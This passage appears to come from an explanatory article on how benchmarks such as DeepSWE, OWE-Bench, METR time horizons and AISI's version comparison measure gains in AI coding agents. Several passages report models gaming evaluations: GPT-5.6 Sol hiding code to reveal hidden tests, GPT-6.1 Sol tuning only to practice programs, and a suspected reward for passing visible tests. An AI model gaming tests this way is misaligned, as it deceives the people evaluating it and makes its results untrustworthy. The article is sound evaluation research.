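The change is clearer over a longer period. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports solve rates at the benchmark's June launch of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%, and only simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Every model tested could rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the large ones. The progress from a calendar utility to a near-perfect copy of gotree is good evidence that models can solve harder problems than they could a year before.

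A smaller rise would be harder to interpret because even failed attempts typically pass 90% or more of the tests. A new version could solve many of these tasks just by handling a few more edge cases, without being able to build anything larger. The size of the programs it completes is therefore more informative than its overall solve rate.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raised a different objection, that many of the target programs are collections of separate, fairly standard functions, so a large task breaks down into many small ones. If so, a longer program requires more sustained work but not necessarily better design. The objection is reasonable for a toolkit with 40 commands but less convincing for an interpreter, whose parts depend heavily on one another.

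Models may also have memorised the original programs, which are open source. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering, and failed to rebuild others they seemed to remember. It concluded that memorisation might have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

Epoch AI has since changed the test for its public leaderboard. It now leaves out the small programs, allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and generally asks for each program in both Go and the much rarer language Ada. Newer models' leaderboard scores are therefore not comparable with Opus 4.7's 56%, which came from the earlier test.

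Scores on program-rebuilding tasks also depend heavily on how the designers choose programs and tests. ProgramBench, by researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, is broadly similar and has 200 programs. When *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an overview of new benchmarks, appeared in June 2026, no model had passed all the tests for any program. Opus 4.6 had passed at least 95% of the tests for 2.5% of the programs and Opus 4.7 for 3%, a difference of one program.

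### New tasks for public projects

The data company Datacurve tried to prevent memorisation without using private code. Its benchmark, DeepSWE, has 113 tasks for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve had the tasks written from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so the solutions are not in any public record of past changes. In one task, the agent must extend a small programming language called ABS so that a programmer can select every second or third item of a list. A model may know the ABS code from training, but nobody had published this change.

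The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve counts an average of 668 lines of code per reference solution, compared with 120 for Pro. The hidden tests check what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it.

ChatAI's *DeepSWE Is a New Coding Agent Benchmark* lists early scores of 56% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for GPT-5.5, a gain equivalent to about 16 tasks. Claude Opus rose less, from 54% for version 4.7 to 58% for version 4.8, a gain of four or five tasks. GPT-5.5's gain is fairly good evidence that it was a better programmer than GPT-5.4, because contamination is an unlikely explanation and many of the tasks are large. The scores don't show whether GPT-5.5 solved tasks that GPT-5.4 never could or just failed less often.

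Since then the top scores have moved closer together. Datacurve revised the grading in June, and LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* collects scores on the revised version from several sources. Meta reports 78.8% for Muse Wonder, Google DeepMind reports 77.9% for Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic reports 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Datacurve measured 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference between Fable 5.2 and Astra is about a quarter of one task. Even larger differences would be hard to interpret, because the developers ran their own models and not all of them used Datacurve's harness.

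On FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 16.5 points and Muse Wonder by 18.5, although both score higher than Astra on DeepSWE. The developers' choice of settings may explain part of this reversal, but the grading probably explains more, since code can meet every requirement of a DeepSWE task and still be too untidy or incomplete for a maintainer to merge. A new version of a model could improve a lot on one benchmark and hardly at all on the other.

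Task-by-task results are the best way to see what a new version has gained, and DeepSWE is unusual in having them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page offers 36,289 individual results, covering 68 test entries on the 113 tasks. Anyone can use them to check whether a new version solves tasks that its predecessor failed every time.

Models with equal scores can solve quite different sets of tasks. On Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI found that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks to the benchmark's standard of good taste. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, while 55 were solved by at least one, so 24 were solved by exactly one. A new version of a model could likewise match its predecessor's score while solving some new problems and failing others that its predecessor solved.

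### When the agent can see only some of the cases

Engineers often have sample data to test on and must write software that also works on data they haven't seen. OWE-Bench, which the data company Mercor published in November 2026, reproduces this situation. It has 26 tasks, eight of them in software engineering and the rest in machine learning, scientific computing and physical engineering. The agent receives a working but mediocre solution and some practice cases, and has between 4 and 18 hours to improve the solution. The grader then scores the result on hidden cases.

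Each task is scored on a scale from 0 to 1, with no pass mark. The scale uses a baseline *b*, the score of the starting solution, and a ceiling *c*, an estimate of the best achievable result. A raw score *r* becomes (*r* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*), with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. In a simplified example, a program takes 100 seconds to run and the best possible time is 20 seconds. An agent that cuts the time to 60 seconds has made half of the possible improvement and scores 50%.

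Cole and colleagues applied the same scoring rule to the practice cases, which the agents could see, and the hidden cases on 21 of the tasks. Across fourteen models, solutions scored 18 points higher on the practice cases. On the software tasks the gap was 20 points, and one attempt in seven passed every practice case but scored zero on the hidden cases.

Tuning to the test produces such a gap. One task is to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python language. Making the interpreter faster speeds up programs in general, including the hidden ones. GPT-6.1 Sol instead sped up the practice programs, which does little for the hidden ones. A benchmark that graded only the practice programs would have given both approaches the same credit.

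Some of the gap has other causes. In two tasks the hidden cases deliberately come from a different setting, such as machines that don't appear in the practice data, and without those tasks the average gap falls to 12 points. Comparing models is more informative because they all face the same cases. Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points, about twice the median of the other thirteen models, and harder hidden cases can't explain the excess. On visible cases it would have ranked fifth instead of eighth. Cole and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they mention, as an untested possibility, training that rewards a model for passing tests it can see.

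The same comparison works for successive versions. If a new version gains ten points on the practice cases and none on the hidden ones, it has become better at fitting the examples in front of it, and a user with different data will notice no benefit. A gain on the hidden cases is much more persuasive. Claude Fable 5.2 made a very large one:

| Hidden cases, 26 tasks, eight attempts each | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
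|---|---|---|
| Average score | 29.1% | 54.6% |
| Average of the best attempt at each task | 45.6% | 68.3% |
| Tasks on which no attempt beat the starting solution | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the time limit used | 65% | 86% |

Greater reliability alone can't explain this rise. Taking only Fable 5.1's best attempt at each task would still give a score nine points below Fable 5.2's average. Both versions beat the starting solution at least once on all 26 tasks, so the rise came from much better solutions rather than from progress on tasks where Fable 5.1 had made none. On one task, the design of an electric aircraft, only one of the 112 attempts by all the models reached the ceiling, and it was by Fable 5.2. Some of the improvement may have come from Fable 5.2 working for longer before it stopped.

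Mercor's choice of tasks also favours Fable 5.2 over Fable 5.1. Mercor used Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to find tasks on which frontier agents already did well, and rejected those tasks. This removed some of Fable 5.1's best tasks but did not directly remove Fable 5.2's. The bias is probably too small to produce a 25-point gain, because the other three models used for filtering still scored between 41% and 44%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Mercor did not use for filtering, scored 39%. But the gain was measured on tasks chosen partly because Fable 5.1 did badly on them, so the two versions may be closer on ordinary engineering work.

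## Measuring difficulty by how long people take

OWE-Bench and DeepSWE have no common unit of difficulty, so we can't tell from Claude Fable 5.2's scores how much harder one set of tasks is than the other. METR uses human working time as that unit. It times skilled people on software tasks of very different lengths, then estimates each model's time horizon, usually the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR can calculate this both for an old model that can only do tasks that take people two seconds and for a new one that can do tasks that take them a day.

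### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. Lee (2026) describes two much longer tasks in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Making a Python tool for testing trading strategies run faster on graphics chips takes a person about eight hours, and fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30.

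According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours. It then runs the model in a harness, usually six to eight times per task, and an automatic scorer passes or fails each attempt regardless of how long the model takes.

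Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, so the formula gives 50%. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight hours to sixteen.

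Suppose a model has *h* = 4 hours and β = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so the chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. A sixteen-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives σ(−1.2), or 23%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. Since σ(1.39) is 0.8, this model's 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes.

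Now compare this model with two possible successors:

| | *h* | β | 1-hour task | 16-hour task | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4 hours | 0.6 | 77% | 23% | 48 minutes |
| Steeper curve | 4 hours | 1 | 88% | 12% | 92 minutes |
| Longer horizon | 8 hours | 0.6 | 86% | 35% | 97 minutes |

The 80% horizon roughly doubles for both successors, but only the later one does better on long tasks. Readers can't tell from the 80% horizon alone whether a model has become more reliable on shorter tasks or better able to complete longer ones, but they can from both horizons together.

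Even together, the 50% and 80% horizons are an imperfect guide to how reliably a model solves the same task on repeated attempts. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the model solves each task in half its attempts, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 83% of the pairs of model and task, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent and success rates followed METR's curve. Much of a rise in the 80% horizon could therefore come from short tasks that the old version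 always failed and the new one always solves.

### Estimates for recent models

METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in early 2026. The previous suite had 170 tasks, including 14 that take people at least eight hours, and the new one has 31 tasks of that length. The new suite and a new harness raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 minutes to 214, though the model was the same. Comparing two model versions therefore requires figures from the same suite.

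| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |

Lee took the Opus 4.6 figures from METR's website in April 2026, and they include a correction that METR made in March. The figures in the other rows predate that correction.

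The intervals for neighbouring models overlap a great deal, which makes it seem less certain which model is ahead than it is. METR calculates each interval by repeatedly resampling tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. The width mostly reflects how much the estimate might change with another set of tasks. Since both models attempt the same tasks, a suite that happens to be easy will usually raise both estimates.

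The choice of tasks can still favour one model over another. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left those out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks that reward optimisation. Opus 4.6 solved one of these every time, though Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Its success rates on three others were 86–100%, compared with 25–50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. So the improvement was probably real, but a company that builds ordinary web software shouldn't expect all of it.

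### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The Decoder reported in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour range, that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. None takes more than 30 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Saturation, which squeezes the top scores together on an ordinary benchmark, here raises the upper end of the confidence interval, because the data contain little evidence against a much longer horizon.

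At that point a single task can shift the estimate by hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14½ hours before the correction, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved it to eight hours or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and METR typically collects about four attempts per task. Few experienced programmers can take a month off to attempt one. When METR released the suite, it had timed people successfully on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

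The curve also becomes less certain. METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve shallower than the data justified and raised the 50% horizon for strong models. METR fixed the mistake on March 3, 2026, which cut recent models' estimates by up to 20% and left Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes.

Later that month METR published a note testing other modelling choices. In one experiment, it altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve decline more gradually as tasks get longer. Without those failures the curve can drop more steeply, and the suite has too few long tasks to constrain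 it. A new version that stopped failing easy tasks could therefore appear worse at long ones. METR found a substantial effect of this kind only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of what the suite can measure.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human times probably affect the horizons too. METR's analysis found that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of its staff's estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to include several whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these, often a factor of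 two in either direction.

Some corrections raise time horizons rather than lower them. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47% but changes their doubling time by less than 10%. This is reassuring for comparing model versions, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles both models' horizons and leaves their ratio unchanged.

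### Whether longer tasks are harder

How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's testers have never seen the code before, whereas someone who maintains a project may know at once where to look. METR accepts this, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not necessarily mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. This matters less when comparing two versions of a model, because both start out unfamiliar with the code.

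Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each METR task was for the models and found almost no relation between difficulty and human time for tasks that take people two to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was thus a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian also used their difficulty estimates to calculate a plain ability score for each model, and once rescaled, these scores almost matched METR's horizons. The chart is therefore good evidence of which models are more capable on these tasks, even for someone who doubts the number of hours.

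The relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI agents is weaker outside programming. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of tasks done through a computer's ordinary screen and controls, compares agents' results with estimates of how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks in the category that would take people longest, 76.3% were hard for agents. In the quickest category, 44.4% were still hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy.

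A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too clean. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, while a real assignment may depend on an old conversation or a colleague's preferences. METR agrees, and its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automated checks, which matters when code has to be good enough to merge.

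Models can also cheat on automatically scored tasks. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR concluded that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. If a new version cheats more than the old one, the difference between their horizons may partly result from METR's scoring rules.

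### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so METR has extended the scale by relying more heavily on its less accurate way of measuring how long people take.

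At that rate, a model released two months after its predecessor would have a time horizon about one and a half times as long. The uncertainty in METR's estimates can easily hide a difference of that size or create a false one, even when both models attempt the same tasks. Over a year, the same rate produces a tenfold increase, which uncertainty is far less likely to explain. Time horizons therefore give much stronger evidence of whether a model solves harder problems when the models compared are a year apart than when they are neighbouring releases such as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

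Models did less impressively on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A count of usable designs would not have shown that improvement.

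Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models can handle far longer tasks in clean tests than in real work. At 80% success, his extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times the task length that OpenAI recorded in its own research work, and 41 times Google's figure. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The exact ratios should be treated with caution because Naam converted scores on a separate capability index into METR hours instead of using measured horizons, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. The slower growth matters more here because it suggests that a new version can improve a lot on clean tasks and much less on the work its users give it.

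METR has begun to use other measures. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggested training AI judges to estimate task lengths, which would remove the need to time people.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead times people while they work with a model. The pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This directly measures how much the newer model helps someone doing that job, but it covers a single task on which people could make progress with either model.

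## Controlled comparisons of successive versions

METR's pilot kept the research task the same and changed the model that people worked with. In a controlled comparison of two versions, the agents attempt the tasks themselves. Each version tries the same tasks several times, in the same harness and with the same limits, so any consistent difference in the results should come from the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published the most useful comparison of this kind in June 2026. In it, McFadyen and colleagues separately measured newer versions' gains in reach, reliability and token efficiency.

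### How AISI compared three generations

The study covers three successive versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran at a high reasoning effort in the same simple harness, which summarised the earlier part of any conversation that grew past 130,000 tokens.

Two of the study's main benchmarks test software work. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. AISI used 86 of the 89 tasks and allowed 10 million tokens per attempt. It also used 100 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, with a limit of 30 million tokens.

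Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In the feedback condition, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and ended the attempt at the first correct one. In the other condition, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, the agent could submit up to 999 answers unless a judge model flagged it for repeating itself. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct.

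For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues then fitted three regressions, which are equations that estimate how an outcome changes with several factors at once. They share one form:

*y* = *a* + *b*₁*g* + *b*₂*e* + *b*₃*ge* + error

Here *g* is the model's release date, and *e* is how easy the task is, measured by the median solve rate across models. The outcome *y* depends on the question:

- For reach, *y* is 1 if the model solved the task in at least two attempts, and 0 otherwise.
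- For reliability, *y* is the share of the model's attempts that solved the task. Only tasks within the model's reach count.
- For token efficiency, *y* is the base-10 logarithm of the median number of output tokens in the model's successful attempts, again only for tasks within reach. This regression also gives every task its own baseline, because some tasks take all models more tokens than others.

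In the study's appendix, release dates are scaled so that the oldest and newest models are 1 apart, and both *g* and *e* are measured from their averages. The coefficient *b*₁ is therefore the estimated change over the whole ten months on a task of average difficulty. A negative *b*₃ in the reach or reliability regression means the gain was larger on harder tasks.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Pro |
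|---|---|---|
| Reach, *b*₁ | +0.248 | +0.035 |
| Reach, *b*₃ | −0.383 | −0.042 (not significant) |
| Reliability, *b*₁ | +0.146 | +0.102 |
| Reliability, *b*₃ | −0.435 (not significant) | −0.138 (not significant) |
| Token efficiency, *b*₁ | −0.174 | −0.092 |
| Tasks within reach of all six models | 50 of 86 | 71 of 100 |

On Terminal-Bench, the share of tasks that a model could solve was about 25 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest, equivalent to 21 of the 86 tasks. The gain was largest on hard tasks. The estimated gain is 40 points for a task that the other models solve 40 points less often than average (0.248 + 0.4 × 0.383), and 13 points for one they solve 30 points more often than average (0.248 − 0.3 × 0.383).

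The result on SWE-bench Pro was different. The newer versions could solve three or four more tasks in a hundred, while reliability on the tasks already within reach rose by ten points. Most of the improvement came from more consistently solving the kind of problem the older versions could already solve.

Newer models also used an estimated 33% fewer output tokens per solution on Terminal-Bench and 19% fewer on SWE-bench Pro. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the tasks that all six models could solve. The reductions were then slightly larger, at 39% and 22%.

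These figures combine ten months of progress at two companies. If progress were even, the three months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would account for about seven points of reach on Terminal-Bench, or six tasks, but the regressions don't estimate that step separately. The significance tests allow for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains but not for the small number of models, so they are good evidence that performance improved over time across these six models and weaker evidence about the next version.

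### What limits the result

All six models could solve 71 of the 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, so Opus 4 and GPT-5 each had at most 29 left to gain. Many of those 29 may be impossible to solve, since OpenAI judged about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks broken. The small coefficient on SWE-bench Pro is therefore poor evidence that newer versions had stopped solving harder problems. Terminal-Bench had 36 tasks that not all six models could solve, and the newer models solved many of them.

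Terminal-Bench 2.0 had faults too. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench (2026) team released a revision that fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, and eight allowed too little time or memory for at least one valid solution. Another specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect. The repairs raised the score of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12.1% and left no task that every tested agent failed. AISI used the version from before the repairs, so some of the newer models' gain may have come from working around faults, a useful skill but not quite the one the benchmark was designed to measure.

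The definition of reach is also generous. According to the appendix, successes count across both conditions, so a model normally has ten attempts to succeed twice, although a chart caption in the same study gives the threshold as two out of five. With ten attempts, a model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice. If its successor solves the task 30% of the time, the chance is 85%. The task will probably count as newly within reach even though the old version could sometimes solve it, so part of the measured gain in reach is a gain in reliability.

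Repeated submissions make the scores higher than they would be for a user who asks for a fix and takes the first answer. Between an attempt's first submission and its last, the success rate rose by 14.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench. A developer whose project has good automated tests gives an agent feedback similar to what it gets in these benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, older and newer models gained about equally from resubmitting, so this probably didn't distort the comparison between versions. On Terminal-Bench, newer models tended to gain less because they got more tasks right the first time, so counting only first submissions might have shown a larger improvement between versions.

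A benchmark with more room for improvement makes it easier to see where the next gains could come from. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 long tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests in which the agent must build on its own earlier code. One task asks for an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then for upgrades from version 5.1 to version 5.5. An attempt succeeds only if every step passes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 18.5% of attempts and solving 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four tries. A successor that solved those same tasks every time would raise the score by 13 points without solving anything new. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model, so a successor could also gain a lot by solving new ones. The models ran in different harnesses, so the benchmark is less suitable for comparing models from different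 developers.

### What a token limit can hide

Most benchmarks stop an attempt at some limit, and that limit affects how large a gain appears. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first produced a correct answer. They could then draw a budget curve from a single set of runs, showing the share of attempts that had succeeded within any number of tokens up to the maximum.

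Suppose an old version solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks within one million tokens per attempt and 45% within ten million, while the new version solves 44% and 65%. The measured gain is four percentage points if the tester stops every attempt at one million tokens, but 20 if the limit is ten million. This happens when the new version can solve harder problems but needs long attempts to do it.

A small budget limit can also exaggerate progress, as it did for successor C in the invented example of ten tasks. If the old version was only less efficient, its success rate eventually matches the new version's as the budget increases. A gap that remains at the largest budgets is a gain in reach or reliability.

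AISI's curves for Terminal-Bench fit the first pattern, in which small budgets understate what the newer models can do. The six models form 15 pairs. In 14 of them the newer model scored higher at the largest budget, and in 12 its curve rose faster once it had begun to solve tasks. The evidence from SWE-bench Pro is weaker, since the corresponding counts are 10 and 9.

However, very large token budgets helped less with software than with some other subjects. Raising the token limit from the most that other testers normally allow to AISI's own maximum added 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-bench Pro. Raising it from one million to ten million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. So a shortage of tokens can't explain why reach grew so little on SWE-bench Pro.

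But testers' usual limits on SWE-bench Pro vary widely, from 50 rounds of work to 250, which AISI converts to roughly 473,000 and 16 million tokens. Comparing an old version's score from one end of that range with a new version's score from the other is close to worthless. Readers often can't check for this. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined across all their benchmarks, 42 omitted the token limit and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task.

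Giving two versions the same number of rounds doesn't give them equal budgets either, because one version may do more in each round. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, ran successive models in one harness on 110 recent tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. The newer model made more of its edits through small Python scripts, and one script can do the work of several commands. A limit of 20 actions would have cut off many more of GPT-5.4's attempts. Newer models don't always take fewer actions, though. Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6, up from 33.2 for Opus 4.8.

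Reasoning effort can change how an agent works more than the version does. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to "xhigh" increased its average number of actions from 24.2 to 43.4, while moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at medium effort made almost no difference. Badertdinov and Golubev also compared 60 pairs of agents whose solve rates were within a point of each other, and every pair differed clearly in at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, such as how often they ran tests. A user may therefore be right that a new version behaves differently even if it solves no more tasks.

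A tester can also divide a budget among several short attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. When McFadyen and colleagues split each budget ten ways, the average success rate at the largest budget rose from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-bench Pro. Older models generally benefited more, so reporting the best of ten attempts tends to make a new version's lead look smaller.

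### Keeping the harness the same

Changing the harness can improve results more than a new model does. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran one model on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks under two configurations of a single harness. The control passed the model its full conversation. The alternative shortened old tool output as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the model completely solved 43 tasks under the control and 72 under the alternative. With a wide window, the results on Verified were close, so an agent that rarely fills its context would benefit much less.

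Newer harnesses aren't necessarily better, however. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code with the same model. The success rate on 50 tasks from Verified did not improve significantly, and early releases sometimes did better than later ones. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points. Even so, users whose coding tool does worse after an update may be wrong to blame the model.

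*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models from four Chinese developers in the same harness. Each of AutoLab's 36 tasks gives the agent a working but mediocre solution, such as a slow sorting program, and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Scores run from 0 to 1. On the tasks about speed, an agent that matches a human expert's solution gets 0.5. Each model attempted each task three times.

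| Older and newer model | Average score | Average of the best attempt at each task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 → K2.6 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| MiMo v2 Pro → v2.5 Pro | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| MiniMax M2.5 → M2.7 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.36 → 0.43 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus → 3.6 Plus | 0.37 → 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.39 |

Three of the newer models improved, but Qwen 3.6 Plus got worse. Its average score on the four graphics-chip programming tasks fell from 0.25 to zero. It often ran out of time without submitting anything, and in one task it submitted a worse solution after wrongly classifying a better one as against the rules. A customer would have been worse off with the new version for this kind of work, though poor use of time may explain as much of the drop as poor programming.

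A model's three attempts at a task typically differed by about 0.3 from best to worst. If the older models varied as much as the newer ones, averaging over 108 attempts leaves an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.03 in the difference between two versions. MiniMax's gain of 0.03 could therefore be luck, but Qwen's loss is far too large to be. Service speed could also have affected the comparison of the two Kimi models, because Xu and colleagues ran K2.5 through Microsoft's cloud service and K2.6 through Cloudflare's, and a faster service lets an agent get more done under a time limit.

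A harness used for both versions may also suit one better than the other. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in a lightweight harness and 0.64 in another with instructions to keep optimising and not submit early. That difference is seven times the gain from K2.5 to K2.6. GPT-5.4 did best of the four models tested in the lightweight harness but did no better in the second one. If a new version leads the old one in two quite different harnesses, its advantage is much more likely to come from the model.

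### Telling a gain from chance

Models don't give the same answer every time, so their scores vary even when nothing has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzes 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models in two harnesses. With one attempt per task, a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, a difference at least as large as many announced gains.

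Suppose two versions each try 500 tasks once. The old one solves 400 (80%) and the new one solves 415 (83%). Someone who has only these two percentages has to treat them as separate samples. The usual test divides the gain by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance:

*z* = (0.83 − 0.80) / √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.83 × 0.17/500) = 0.03/0.0245 ≈ 1.2

If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 22% of the time. Researchers usually want *z* to reach 1.96, which corresponds to 5%.

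However, both versions tried the same tasks, and the task-by-task results contain more information. Say that the new version solved 30 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 15 that the old one solved. The other 455 had the same outcome for both versions, so they don't help to decide which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 45 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test becomes:

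*z* = (30 − 15) / √(30 + 15) ≈ 2.2

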